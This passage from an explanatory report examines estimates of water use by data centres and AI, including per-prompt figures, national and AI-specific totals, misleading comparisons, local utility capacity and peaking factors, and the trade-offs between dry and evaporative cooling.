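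The conclusion for water would hold even with quite large errors. If a prompt consumed ten times as much, it would still take 1,200 prompts a day. Eating habits matter far more. According to Sentient, a kilogram of beef takes about 925 litres (244 gallons) of water, not counting rain. Heavy use of agents consumes more than ordinary prompting, but the amount is still modest. The average day of Claude Code use in the Skeptical Science data would consume about 17 litres (4.4 gallons), or 1% of the daily total.

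None of this shows that AI's total water use is small or will stay the same. Google's carbon emissions grew by 11% in 2024, as Calma reports, though the energy used by a median prompt fell steeply for much of that year. People sent more prompts, and the company's computers also do a lot of other work.

A per-prompt average also does not show where the water comes from. In Li and colleagues' estimates, the same GPT-3 response evaporates 6.5 millilitres at a data centre in Arizona and 0.6 millilitres at one in Virginia, and the user cannot tell which one produced it. Even the Arizona figure would be of little help to an Arizona town asked to supply a new data centre, because the town would need to know how many prompts the site will process and how much of the water it will need on the hottest days.

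## National totals, forecasts and comparisons

Researchers cannot calculate a country's total water use from water per prompt, because companies rarely publish how many prompts they answer. They instead estimate how much electricity the country's data centres use and apply the earlier equation for direct and indirect water. They have little data to check the result against. *Answering your questions about data centers and water* (Trygve M., 2026), an article for the data website USAFacts, explains that the US federal government has a few figures and local governments have some for individual projects, but nobody has combined them.

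### What 31 studies had in common

Masanet looked for every study with its own estimate of data centres' water use for a city, a state, a country or the world. He searched academic databases and the web, followed citations backwards and forwards, and included anything published by 15 September 2026, peer-reviewed or not. He excluded studies of individual sites, studies of water per prompt, and market research that only paying customers can read in full. That left 31 studies, 90% of them published since 2023.

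He then drew up 14 rules of good practice, such as justifying every input and giving a range rather than a single number, and scored each study from 1 to 3 on each rule. He is the review's only author, and he co-wrote one of the studies he scored, the 2024 Berkeley report. But he published his reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

The studies did best on scope, with 68% stating exactly which kinds of water and which stages they covered, but only 35% defined those kinds of water unambiguously. Their lowest average score was 1.2, for hydropower. Of the 27 studies that covered indirect water, 23 (85%) neither explained how they had counted evaporation from reservoirs nor mentioned that their figures might include it. About a third of all the studies gave single numbers without discussing uncertainty. Masanet saw no general improvement over time. Twelve of the 18 studies from before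 2026 were peer-reviewed, compared with only four of the 13 from 2026.

The studies are also less independent than their number suggests, so similar estimates of direct water use may come from the same source. Masanet traced the cooling figures in the 27 studies that estimated direct water use. Ten used simulated values that could be traced back to a single 2020 model, which he helped to build. Another ten relied on one of two estimates published in 2016. Four gave no source, and only three used recent values from operators' reports or commercial directories.

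### A 24-fold gap for one country in one year

To show how much the inputs matter, Masanet estimated the water consumption of American data centres in 2030 twice, once with low values from the literature and once with high ones. The electricity figures come from two scenarios by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American industry research body. The last two columns below, which are not in his review, give the total when only one input changes.

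| Input | Low | High | Low total if this input is raised | High total if this input is lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 | × 2.1 | ÷ 2.1 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | × 2.7 | ÷ 1.2 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | × 1.6 | ÷ 1.5 |
| Water intensity of electricity (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 | × 5.9 | ÷ 3.6 |

Because the electricity is in terawatt-hours, the results are in billions of litres. With the low values, direct and indirect consumption come to

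295 × 0.22 + 295 × 1.04 × 1.11 = 64.9 + 340.5 = 405 (107 billion gallons).

With the high values they come to

612 × 2.5 + 612 × 1.75 × 7.6 = 1,530 + 8,140 = 9,670 (2.6 trillion gallons).

The second total is 24 times the first. WUE has the widest range of the four inputs (its high value is 11 times its low one), but direct use is only 16% of either total, so the water intensity of electricity contributes most to the gap. If both calculations used the Berkeley laboratory's intensity of 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour, the second total would be 4.4 times the first.

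Much of the disagreement about water intensity comes from how hydropower is counted rather than from different expectations about the future. The high value, 7.6 litres, is the 2-gallon average from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory's 2003 report, which uses data from 1995 to 2000. Most of it is evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. The low value comes from Guidi and Dominici's calculation with hydropower's water set to zero. Setting it to zero in the older figure too would reduce that figure to about 1.6 litres and the gap from 24-fold to about 8-fold.

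These studies often use old grid data. The 2022 international standard for WUE does not help much, because its example values for different kinds of power plant were published in 2002. American utilities have since replaced a lot of coal power with gas, wind and solar, which consume less water.

Nobody has published either total as a forecast, and both look unlikely. The high total assumes a PUE of 1.75, well above Smith and colleagues' American average of 1.45 for 2024. It also implies that data centres will use 1,071 terawatt-hours in all, while the nine recent projections compared by the Electric Power Research Institute range from 235 to a little over 1,000. The low total is less than half of Berkeley's estimate for 2023 of about 862 billion litres (228 billion gallons), even though it assumes more than twice as much computing electricity. Most of that difference comes from the grid figure,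 so a reader who compared the two totals might mistakenly conclude that water use was about to fall steeply.

Forecasts by a single team avoid some of this mixing, but they still depend on how much electricity data centres will use. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid cite projections that data centres will use 6.7% to 12% of American electricity by 2028 and 9% to 17% by 2030, up from about 4.4% in 2023. For direct water consumption in 2028, Li and colleagues cite Berkeley's range of 150 to 280 billion litres (40 to 74 billion gallons), two to four times the 2023 level.

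### Estimates for AI alone

Researchers must estimate AI's share of the total separately, because data-centre operators do not report it. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, looked for environmental reports from 11 companies that run AI hardware. Two had published no report, and the other nine did not separate AI from the rest of their computing.

Researchers therefore infer AI's share from the hardware. They estimate how many AI chips manufacturers can make or have shipped, and multiply by the power each machine draws. This requires assumptions about how soon operators install the chips and how hard they run them. In earlier work, De Vries-Gao estimated AI's demand at 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024, or 20% of the 47.4 gigawatts that all data centres drew on average that year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated 15%.

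De Vries-Gao also projected that AI's power demand could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025, and described this as almost half of data centres' demand. But he divided by the 2024 total, which leaves out the new AI machines. If other computing stayed at 38 gigawatts, the total would be 61 gigawatts and AI's share would be 38%.

From these figures he calculated that AI would consume 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres of water in 2025 (83 to 202 billion gallons), directly and indirectly. Both ends of the range assume about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, of which 3.4 is for power generation, so they differ only in how much electricity AI uses. The lower end assumes AI draws 9.4 gigawatts all year and the upper end 23 gigawatts, although he said demand was rising from one to the other. If demand rose steadily, it would average about 16 gigawatts, and AI would consume about 540 billion litres.

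The 3.4-litre figure is more debatable. The IEA estimated that data centres worldwide consumed 560 billion litres (148 billion gallons) of water in 2023, including 373 billion for electricity. The electricity portion works out at 1.04 litres per kilowatt-hour, which de Vries-Gao considers far too low. Meta is the only company in his sample that reports its indirect water use, and its figure for the same year was 3.62 litres. He also matched the American data centres of Apple, Google and Meta to Berkeley's figures for their local grids, and got a weighted average of 3.40. A 2025 press release from his university, VU Amsterdam, *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint*, therefore says that indirect use is probably three to four times the official estimate.

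Hydropower could explain much of this difference too. Meta's data centre in Prineville, Oregon, used 13% of the electricity in De Vries-Gao's Meta sample but accounted for 42% of the indirect water, because the figure for the local grid is 11.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. Without Prineville, the average for Meta's American sites falls from 3.50 litres to 2.34. The IEA's figure of 1.04 litres is close to Guidi and Dominici's 1.11 without hydropower, so the agency may have left out most reservoir evaporation, though this is a guess. De Vries-Gao does not discuss hydropower, and he applies an average from American sites to the whole world.

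Li and colleagues' estimate for 2027 starts from a forecast that de Vries-Gao made in 2023, also based on chip shipments, that AI would use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours. They assumed a PUE of 1.1, which raises the electricity to 93.5 to 147.4 terawatt-hours. For withdrawal, they used 1.2 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing on site and 43.8 litres per kilowatt-hour at the power station:

- direct withdrawal: 0.11 to 0.16 billion cubic metres
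- indirect withdrawal: 4.10 to 6.46 billion cubic metres

These add up to the headline figure of 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres, almost 98% of which is water that power stations withdraw. Using 1.0 and 3.14 litres instead gives the range for consumption, 380 to 600 billion litres.

That is very close to de Vries-Gao's range, but the two estimates are for different years. They are based on roughly the same water use per kilowatt-hour but different amounts of electricity. At 9.4 gigawatts, AI was already using electricity at a rate of 82 terawatt-hours a year at the end of 2024, nearly the bottom of the range forecast for 2027. At 23 gigawatts, the rate is 201 terawatt-hours a year, well above the top of the range. Li and colleagues call their estimate conservative and point out that Berkeley's projections imply AI in the United States alone could consume up to about 2 billion cubic metres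 (530 billion gallons) of water in 2028.

| Estimate | What it covers | Year | Kind of water use | Billion litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | All US data centres | 2023 | Consumption, direct and indirect | 862 |
| IEA | All data centres worldwide | 2023 | Consumption, including hardware manufacture | 560 |
| De Vries-Gao | AI worldwide | 2025 | Consumption, direct and indirect | 312.5–764.6 |
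| Li and colleagues | AI worldwide | 2027 | Consumption, direct and indirect | 380–600 |
| Li and colleagues | AI worldwide | 2027 | Withdrawal, direct and indirect | 4,200–6,600 |
| Masanet, low inputs | All US data centres | 2030 | Consumption, direct and indirect | 405 |
| Masanet, high inputs | All US data centres | 2030 | Consumption, direct and indirect | 9,670 |

Berkeley's total for one country is higher than the IEA's total for the whole world in the same year, so the two cannot both be right if they count the same things.

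### Homes, golf courses and countries

Hardly anyone can picture a billion litres, so writers look for a familiar comparison. Otherwise, they often use a phrase like "a large amount of water", which Trygve M. found in a major news outlet. Readers learn very little from it without knowing the data centre's size, cooling system and location.

Of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed, 18 compared data centres with other users of water, and 11 of those failed his test. Some compared consumption with withdrawal, probably in part because most of the studies estimate consumption, while the statistics that are easiest to find for homes and countries measure intake or withdrawal. Others used vague units, such as Olympic swimming pools of unstated volume, or gave no source for the other user's figure.

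His rule is to compare intake with intake, withdrawal with withdrawal, and consumption with consumption. The figures should also cover the same boundary, so they should both include indirect water or both exclude it.

The average American home takes in 138 gallons (522 litres) a day for indoor use, and most of that goes down the drain. Dividing data centres' direct consumption by this number is misleading because it compares consumption with intake. The table shows this calculation for Berkeley's figure of 66 billion litres in 2023, then compares intake with intake and consumption with consumption. The last two comparisons assume that data centres consume 74% of their intake, the median in the Pacific Institute's data, and that homes consume 12%, the average for public water supplies.

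| What is compared | Equivalent number of homes |
|---|---|
| Data centres' consumption with homes' intake | 350,000 |
| Data centres' intake with homes' intake | 470,000 |
| Data centres' consumption with homes' consumption | 2.9 million |

The mismatched comparison makes data centres look smaller than either of the other comparisons does. The last figure is rough because the 12% includes businesses and garden watering, and indoor use alone probably consumes less.

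**Golf courses.** Google compares the water its sites consume with the amount needed to irrigate a number of golf courses. Golf courses are a fairer comparison than homes, since most irrigation water evaporates from the soil or through the leaves. But a course in a desert needs far more irrigation than one in a rainy place, so the comparison has to specify where the courses are. It also covers only water used on site. De Vries-Gao estimates that Google's American data centres consumed 18.3 billion litres on site in 2023 and 57.5 billion through their electricity (4.8 and 15.2 billion gallons). Including both would roughly quadruple the number of golf courses. His figure for electricity is approximate, because he had to assume that every site uses water at the company's average rate.

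Masanet gave Li and colleagues full marks for comparing AI's projected water withdrawal in 2027 with that of Denmark (0.98 billion cubic metres a year) and the United Kingdom (8.42 billion). But "half of the United Kingdom" describes only the bottom of their range, and the top is 78% of the UK's withdrawal. They did not compare consumption because their source, the CIA's *World Factbook*, lists only withdrawals.

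Even a correctly matched comparison with a country depends on how that country cools its power stations, because cooling with seawater takes much less fresh water for the same amount of electricity. The result also depends on what counts as withdrawal. If Li and colleagues had included the water that flows through hydropower turbines, at 386 litres per kilowatt-hour, their estimate of AI's withdrawal would have been 36 to 57 billion cubic metres, or four to seven times the United Kingdom's.

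**Bottled water.** De Vries-Gao writes that AI's water footprint may be in the same range as the world's annual consumption of bottled water, 446 billion litres (118 billion gallons). Masanet also gave this comparison full marks, but it seems to break his rule. People "consume" bottled water by drinking it, and most of it soon reaches a sewer, whereas AI's footprint is mainly evaporated water. The bottled-water figure also leaves out the water used to make the bottles and generate the bottling plants' electricity. The comparison gives a sense of volume, but readers could easily take it to mean that AI uses up as much drinking water as the world buys in bottles.

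ITIF calculates that data centres' direct and indirect consumption in 2023 was less than 1% of all the water consumed in the United States. Both figures are for consumption, and both include power stations. The real share is probably lower, because Berkeley's figure for data centres includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs and the national total, from the U.S. Geological Survey, probably does not. Leaving out hydropower would cut the data centres' figure by more than half.

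The same claim becomes misleading if one figure measures withdrawal and the other consumption. Ceres's 3.4 trillion gallons is withdrawal, and dividing it by the same national consumption could give a share as high as 15% for data centres in only seven states. The "less than 1%" figure is for 2023, before much of the forecast growth.

A national percentage is reasonable evidence that data centres are not about to exhaust the country's water, but much weaker evidence about any particular place. ITIF accepts this. It finds no universal national water problem but real concerns in some regions, and it wants each watershed assessed separately.

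## Local scarcity, peak demand and the choice of sites

Equal withdrawals count the same in a national total whichever river they come from, but a data centre that one river could supply easily might take all the water in another. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a calculation in which withdrawing 14 million litres (3.7 million gallons) a day would take 0.05% of the flow available from the Missouri River in a drought, but 104% of the flow available from Arizona's Salt River.

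Sometimes the river has enough water but the local utility cannot treat and deliver enough of it. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, Han and colleagues project that if data centres' water efficiency does not improve, their intake in 2030 will equal only 0.6 to 1.1% of the US public water supply. But that supply is divided among about 50,000 community water systems, most of them very small, and a utility cannot easily send spare water to another state. In the latest federal survey, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average spare treatment capacity of 0.84 million gallons (3.2 million litres) on their day of highest demand. A data centre with 100 megawatts of computing equipment and evaporative cooling generally takes in 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons (1.9 to 9.5 million litres) on its own day of highest demand.

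### Water stress and the source of the water

Water stress is the ratio of water demand in a basin to the basin's renewable supply. If rain and rivers provide 100 billion litres a year and people demand 45 billion, the ratio is 0.45. Wu, Hua and Ding (2025), in *Not All Water Consumption Is Equal*, follow the World Resources Institute in calling a ratio below 0.1 low, 0.1 to 0.4 medium and above 0.4 high.

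The type of source also matters. Drinking water takes up capacity at a treatment plant. Groundwater comes from an aquifer, which may refill slowly. Reclaimed water is treated sewage, which a utility can sell for cooling instead of releasing it. According to the Water Foundation, municipal systems supply 97% of the water that American data centres take in. That share can include reclaimed water as well as drinking water, because many of these utilities sell both. Amazon's cloud business uses reclaimed water at 24 sites.

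Using reclaimed water reduces demand on the drinking-water plant but does not necessarily protect the river's flow. If a town used to release its treated sewage into the river upstream of other users, a data centre that evaporates that water leaves them with less.

The source of the water also weakens Google's comparison of its data centres with golf courses. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade et al.) reports that public water systems supply only 7 to 9% of the water golf courses use.

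### The hottest day of the year

Utilities size their treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. The peaking factor is the demand on that day divided by average daily demand. For a public water system's ordinary customers taken together, it is usually 1.5 to 2.5. *The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026) reports estimated factors of about 6.5 and 30 for two data centres.

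The first is in West Des Moines, Iowa, where the utility publishes its largest customers' monthly use. The data centre's highest metered monthly intake between 2022 and 2025 was 4.30 times its average. Han and colleagues estimated the daily peak by multiplying that ratio by 1.5, the minimum adjustment in planning guidance, which gives 6.45 times the average.

The factor of 30 comes from plans for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin. The company requested a peak intake of 700,000 gallons (2.6 million litres) a day, against an average of about 23,000 gallons (87,000 litres). Ren calls it a "zero-water" data centre. Its AI servers do not need the water, but its other servers do, for up to 480 hours a year. A large office building uses 18,000 gallons on an average day, according to figures Cooley and Shimabuku compiled. The site would take in little more than that on an average day, but on its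 peak day it could take in nearly 40 times as much as the office building's average.

Cooling systems that save water over the year often have higher peaking factors. Suppose a site with cooling towers takes in an average of 1 million litres a day and has a peaking factor of 2.2. It switches to dry coolers that spray water only in hot weather, which cuts the average to 200,000 litres a day but raises the factor to 10. Annual intake falls by 80%, but peak daily intake falls only from 2.2 million to 2 million litres, so the utility needs nearly as much capacity as before.

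A high peaking factor doesn't by itself show a large burden, since the site may just use very little water in winter. A site could even lower its factor by wasting water in January, so the utility needs to know the peak in litres.

### How much capacity data centres could need

Han and colleagues estimated how much new capacity these peaks could require nationally. They took water and electricity use from the 2024 reports of 12 companies. Five were large technology companies, which had about 86% of the computing load at data centres run by such companies. The other seven rent out data-centre space and had only 22% of the computing load at rental sites. They then projected growth to 2030 and multiplied average daily water intake by a peaking factor of 4.5.

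In their high-growth case, average intake rises from 79 million gallons a day in 2024 to 402 million in 2030. Multiplying the increase of 323 million by 4.5 gives about 1,450 million, the top of their range for new capacity, which is 697 to 1,451 million gallons (2.6 to 5.5 billion litres) a day. Across that range, construction would cost $7 billion to $58 billion, at $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons of daily capacity.

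The main assumption is that data centres will use as much water per kilowatt-hour in 2030 as they did in 2024. If that rate falls by 10% a year, the range drops to 227–604 million gallons (0.9–2.3 billion litres) a day. But this lower range still assumes a peaking factor of 4.5. If operators save water by spraying only on hot days, the factor will probably rise, and 227 million gallons may be too low.

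The peaking factor matters just as much in the main estimate. Doubling the factor from 3 to 6 would double the estimate, from about 465 to 970 million gallons to about 930 to 1,940 million. Han and colleagues describe 4.5 as conservative, because companies often plan for factors of 6 to 8 at their newest sites. Measured factors for large groups of data centres are lower, at 3.5 to 3.7 for Northern Virginia as a whole.

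They compare the new capacity, which is a peak figure, with New York City's average supply of about 1,000 million gallons a day. They partly acknowledge the mismatch when they say that the capacity could not serve the city on its peak days. Data centres' average intake is projected to increase by 155 to 323 million gallons a day, about a sixth to a third of New York's supply. The capacity figure also adds up peaks that will fall on different days in different regions. It is useful for estimating how much equipment utilities would have to build, but not how much water data centres would take on any one day.

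### One data centre against one utility

Akinade and colleagues propose an index for individual sites. They divide a data centre's peak-day consumption by the most water its utility can deliver in a day:

index = average intake × share consumed × peaking factor ÷ utility's capacity.

Across ten American sites, the index ranges from 0.2% in Henderson, Nevada, to 134% in Lebanon, Indiana, where Meta is building a data centre. Henderson's figure is low because the regional system there is enormous. For Lebanon, the calculation is

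4.81 × 0.77 × 6.3 = 23.3 million litres (6.2 million gallons) a day,

compared with a capacity of 17.4 million litres (4.6 million gallons).

Dividing by the utility's capacity makes the index much more useful to a town than a national percentage. But the index includes only the water that evaporates, whereas the utility has to deliver all of the intake. Using intake would raise Lebanon's figure to 174%.

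Lebanon's 134% also appears to compare future demand with present capacity. Akinade and colleagues describe 4.81 million litres as the intake of the current phase. Multiplied by 6.3, that is 30.3 million litres (8 million gallons), exactly the daily capacity promised to Meta for 2031. By then Lebanon should have a new supply of 94.6 million litres (25 million gallons) a day, which is also under construction. Measured against that supply, the index is 25%, or 32% if calculated from intake. The 134% is a good reason to build the new supply before the data centre reaches full size, but it does not mean the town will run out of water.

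The other inputs are rough too. Six of the ten peaking factors are default values. The one for Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, appears to be the estimate for a different site, in West Des Moines. For Botetourt County, Virginia, Akinade and colleagues treat the 2 million gallons (7.6 million litres) a day that Google has reserved as average intake and multiply it by 2.5. A reservation normally has to cover the peak, so this probably counts the peak twice.

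A low index also does not mean that the river has water to spare. Data centres in Northern Virginia consume about 15 million gallons (57 million litres) on their peak day, less than 2% of what the region's three big utilities can deliver. Yet they account for 9% of the water the Washington area consumes in a year, and up to 12% in summer. Southern Nevada can easily deliver the water but has little to spare. The authorities there have banned evaporative cooling in new developments, even though Henderson, a city in the region, has the lowest index of the ten.

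### Weighting water by scarcity

Some researchers try to combine volume and scarcity in one number. Wu and colleagues add a data centre's direct and indirect water consumption and multiply the total by the water stress of the local basin. By this measure, consuming a billion litres at a stress of 0.3 scores higher than consuming 200 million litres at 0.6.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Google's American data centres, using projected water stress as far ahead as 2080. Sites in medium-stress regions had more than twice the weighted impact of those in high-stress regions, because they consumed much more water. The indirect part is approximate. Google does not publish each site's electricity use, so they substituted the capacity of the largest data centre listed within 100 miles.

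The season also matters. For the same AI request, the weighted impact was lower in Arizona than in Wyoming from January to March, but at times more than twice as high from April to June. A company that can move work between sites could act on this difference, but an annual average would not show it.

Multiplying everything by the data centre's local stress has a serious flaw, because the power stations may be in other basins. *Balancing Bits and Drops* criticises Wu and colleagues' method for not separating the two. Suppose a site consumes 100 million litres directly in a basin with a stress of 0.1, and its power stations consume 300 million in basins with a stress of 0.6. Wu and colleagues' method gives

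(100 + 300) × 0.1 = 40.

Weighting each part by its own basin gives

100 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.6 = 190.

*Balancing Bits and Drops* takes the second approach, tracing electricity to the power plants in each grid region. It also uses monthly figures by county, based on how much water remains after the needs of people and ecosystems are met. It estimates that moving computing work between places and times could cut stress-weighted consumption by up to 25%. This is an upper limit because the calculation assumes operators know future conditions.

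Direct and indirect water consumption also raise the most concern in different places. Guidi and Dominici found that direct consumption overlaps with high water stress mainly in western and south-central river basins, while the worst combinations of heavy indirect consumption and fossil-fuelled power are often in the east. They gave every site the same WUE, so their results for direct consumption reflect where the data centres are rather than how each one is cooled.

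Weighted totals are useful for ranking sites, but they are no longer measured in litres. Wu and colleagues report that one request in Quincy, Washington, has over 1,000 times the weighted impact it would have in low-stress places. Much of that factor must come from dividing by a stress value close to zero. The ratio cannot establish whether a litre used in Quincy does hundreds of times as much harm. Anyone who publishes a weighted total should therefore also give the litres and the weights.

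### What "high stress" leaves out

A simpler method is to label each place as water-stressed or not and count the data centres in the stressed places. The count depends heavily on the definition of water stress. Rosa and Sangiorgio (2026), in *A quarter of all data centres are now in water-stressed areas*, include places where water consumption exceeds the renewable supply in at least one month a year. S&P Global's *Beneath the surface* uses high water stress as its criterion. Frank (2026) reports in *Heat waves and drought imperil data center operations, report says* that an analysis by First Street, a climate-modelling company, also includes extreme heat.

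| Data centres counted | Label | Share | Where reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,347 worldwide | At least one month of scarcity a year | 25% | Rosa and Sangiorgio |
| The same 9,347 | At least five months | 15% | Rosa and Sangiorgio |
| The same 9,347 | At least nine months | 6% | Rosa and Sangiorgio |
| 9,055 worldwide | High water stress | 43% | S&P Global |
| All worldwide | Extreme heat or water scarcity | 54% | Frank |
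| Existing US sites | High or extremely high water stress | Nearly a third | Cooley and Shimabuku |
| US sites built or in development since 2022 | High water stress | Two-thirds | Cooley and Shimabuku |
| 4,147 US sites | At least one month of elevated stress | Nearly 75% | *Balancing Bits and Drops* |

Rosa and Sangiorgio explain that the number of months matters because stored water can get a region through one dry month, but a shortage of five months or more usually means drawing down groundwater and rivers.

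A widely repeated claim is that two-thirds of 809 planned American data centres are in areas short of water. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) uses both "drought zones" and "areas with water shortages" in its headline. Drought means a place is drier than normal for that place, while water stress compares demand with supply. A rainy county can be in drought and still have plenty of water, and a desert city can be short of water in a normal year. After a wet winter, the share of planned sites in drought could fall sharply even if the plans had not changed.

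Accurately labelling a site as being in a dry place doesn't show how much water it will use. *Data Center Water and Electricity Consumption in Nevada* (Henzl and McKenna, 2026) reports that the planned 28.5-megawatt Webb data centre in Reno is expected to use 2 acre-feet of water a year (2.5 million litres, or 650,000 gallons). Google's data centre in Henderson, also in Nevada, consumed more than 630 acre-feet in 2024 (777 million litres, or 205 million gallons). A tally of sites in dry places would count each as one.

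So the claim about the 809 sites is a reason to ask how each will be cooled and where its water will come from. A regulator who rejected sites based on the label would turn down a dry-cooled data centre in Reno and approve one in Georgia that uses much more water.

### When dry cooling saves water

At the hypothetical Michigan site, air cooling saved water overall although it used more electricity. Whether dry cooling does so elsewhere follows from the earlier equation for total consumption. Each kilowatt-hour of computing saves the reduction in WUE and adds the increase in PUE multiplied by the grid's water intensity. Dry cooling therefore lowers the total only if

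water intensity of electricity < (WUE saved) ÷ (PUE added).

The table shows this calculation for two sites. The first replaces its cooling towers, which saves 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour and raises the PUE by 0.2. The second already has dry coolers and stops spraying them on hot days, which saves 0.3 litres and raises the PUE by 0.1. The last three columns show the change in total water consumption, in litres per kilowatt-hour of computing, on three grids. The low-water grid consumes 1.41 litres per kilowatt-hour, a value that Guidi and Dominici use as a benchmark. The middle grid consumes 4.52 litres, Berkeley's average for American data centres. The high-water grid, which serves Meta's site in Prineville, Oregon, consumes 11.3 litres.

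| Change at the site | Break-even intensity (litres per kWh) | Low-water grid | Average grid | High-water grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace towers with dry cooling | 7.5 | −1.22 | −0.60 | +0.76 |
| Stop spraying dry coolers | 3.0 | −0.16 | +0.15 | +0.83 |

Replacing towers saves water on the first two grids but not on the third. The third result depends on counting evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, which hardly changes when a data centre uses more electricity. If a gas plant consuming 1.17 litres per kilowatt-hour supplies the extra power, both changes save water on all three grids. Dry cooling therefore usually saves water overall, at least at a site that would otherwise have cooling towers. The objection that it merely moves water use to the power station is stronger where a site already uses little water directly.

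Weighting water use by scarcity can again change whether dry cooling helps. On the average grid, replacing cooling towers with dry cooling saves 1.5 litres at the site and adds 0.9 at power stations. If stress is 0.8 at the site and 0.2 at the power stations, the weighted saving is 1.2 and the weighted increase is 0.18. If the stress values are swapped, the saving is 0.3 and the increase is 0.72, so dry cooling raises weighted water use even though it saves 0.6 litres overall. *Balancing Bits and Drops* likewise finds that dry cooling helps mainly in highly stressed regions, and only where it uses little extra electricity.

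### The same heatwave on the power grid

Electricity grids also have to meet their highest demand, which in much of the United States comes on hot summer afternoons. A dry-cooled data centre needs the most extra power at that time. Suppose that on the hottest afternoon, a site with 100 megawatts of computing has a PUE of 1.15 with cooling towers and 1.40 with dry coolers and chillers. Dry cooling would then need 25 megawatts more than towers, but the towers would have to take in about 4.7 million litres (1.2 million gallons) of water a day if they ran at four cycles of concentration and removed all the computers' heat by evaporation.

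The extra electricity needed for non-evaporative cooling is much smaller as an annual average than at the summer peak. Han and colleagues cite two Nevada data centres run by the same company. The one that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling has an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the other. For the summer peak, Ren quotes Amazon's claim that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana data centres "reduces electricity demand by 25-35%".

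It is not clear whether Amazon's percentage is a share of the whole site's electricity or only of the power used for cooling, which a utility would need to know when deciding whether to build a power plant or a water main. If it is a share of the whole site's electricity, the dry-cooled version would need a peak PUE of at least 1.33 to 1.54, because better cooling cannot save the power the computers use. Akinade and colleagues describe it as a share of cooling power alone, although their table of cooling systems applies a similar penalty to the whole site. For a dry-cooled site drawing 145 megawatts in a heatwave, 100 of them for computing, a 30% saving would be 44 megawatts if the percentage applies to the whole site and at most 14 if it applies only to cooling.

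Han and colleagues suggest that operators cool by evaporating water when the grid is short of power, and use more electricity instead when the utility is short of water. This should work well if one system has capacity to spare. But the same heat that strains the grid also makes people water their lawns, so both systems may be near their limits on the same afternoon.

Liquid cooling makes the choice easier if the chips can tolerate warm liquid. Zhang and colleagues found that dry coolers can work without chillers almost all year in every American climate if the liquid can be as warm as 49 °C. If dry cooling adds only 0.03 to the PUE instead of 0.2 and still saves 1.5 litres, the break-even intensity rises from 7.5 to 50 litres per kilowatt-hour. Only some of the highest estimates for hydropower exceed that. The extra demand on the grid during a heatwave is also smaller.

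Some demand for water remains because air still removes about 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks, and storage and ordinary servers usually need cooler air. The result will probably resemble the Wisconsin site, with almost no water use for most of the year and a large request for water on the hottest days.

### How water figures have affected siting decisions

Water's low price gives operators little reason to save it. Henzl and McKenna estimated that by 2033, cooling 12 planned Nevada projects would consume between 5,021 and 37,343 acre-feet of water a year (6.2 to 46 billion litres, or 1.6 to 12.2 billion gallons), depending on the WUE assumed. In the middle case, the cooling water would cost about $1 million a year and the electricity $2.8 billion. At those prices, 1.5 litres of water costs about a hundredth of a cent, and a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity costs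 about a cent. Treated drinking water usually costs more, but an operator comparing only the water and electricity bills would still choose evaporation.

Cooley and Shimabuku conclude from the number of new sites in dry areas that water has not been a major factor in choosing locations. Where water has mattered, it has more often been because of a shortage of capacity, a drought or local opposition.

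Meta says that its data centre in Lebanon, Indiana, will have a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water. But the site will use evaporation on the hottest days, so it has an allocation of 8 million gallons (30 million litres) of water a day. It also has 4 million gallons a day of sewage capacity. The full water supply should arrive in 2031, as part of works costing more than $1 billion that the state is helping to finance. The shortage has not stopped the project, but until 2031 it may keep the data centre from running at full capacity. It is too early to tell from metered use how much of the allocation the site will need.

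Google planned a data centre in Uruguay that would use 7.6 million litres (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day, according to Akinade and colleagues. The country then had its worst drought in 70 years, and Google switched to air cooling after public opposition. Akinade and colleagues do not say whether this figure was an average or a peak. Either would be a good reason to reconsider the plan in a country short of drinking water, but only the peak would show whether the waterworks could cope. In Chile, an environmental court partly overturned a Google permit in 2024.

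The water utility in West Des Moines, Iowa, had meter readings to work from when it said in 2022 that it would consider more data centres only if they could "significantly reduce peak water usage" compared with existing ones. That condition fits the problem better than a limit on annual use or WUE, which a site could meet by using almost no water in winter. The data centre with the peaking factor of about 6.5 was the utility's largest customer by annual volume in 2024 and 2025, although its use was fairly low in the cooler months.

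A developer in Port Washington, Wisconsin, asked for 1.2 million gallons (4.5 million litres) of water a day, reportedly for cooling, and later said it was for fighting fires. The town had less than 2 million gallons a day to spare, and the request led to an upgrade costing over $100 million, which the developer is paying for. The purpose may make little difference to the pipes the utility needs, but it greatly affects how much water is withdrawn, because water reserved for fires mostly stays unused.

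In California's Imperial Valley, a developer sued in June 2026 for 260 million gallons (984 million litres) a year from the Colorado River, after saying that the project would not need river water. This account comes from *Colorado River Water Should Not Go to Water-Intensive Data Centers* (2026), a statement by Food & Water Watch, which opposes the project. It also estimates that California's alfalfa farms consumed 538 billion gallons (2 trillion litres) in 2025, about 2,000 times the developer's request. The request is small compared with alfalfa farming, but an annual total does not show whether the local canals and treatment plants could supply the site in July.

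## How water figures shape public argument

English-language news outlets published about 8,000 stories mentioning data centres and water use in 2021, over 24,000 in 2025 and over 50,000 in the first half of 2026, by Masanet's count. Some of these probably mentioned water only in passing. American politicians have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on the subject since January 2025. Masanet suspects that new estimates prompt stories and bills, which then prompt researchers to produce more estimates. This makes it hard to tell how much any one estimate changes what people think or what companies build.

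### What people told pollsters

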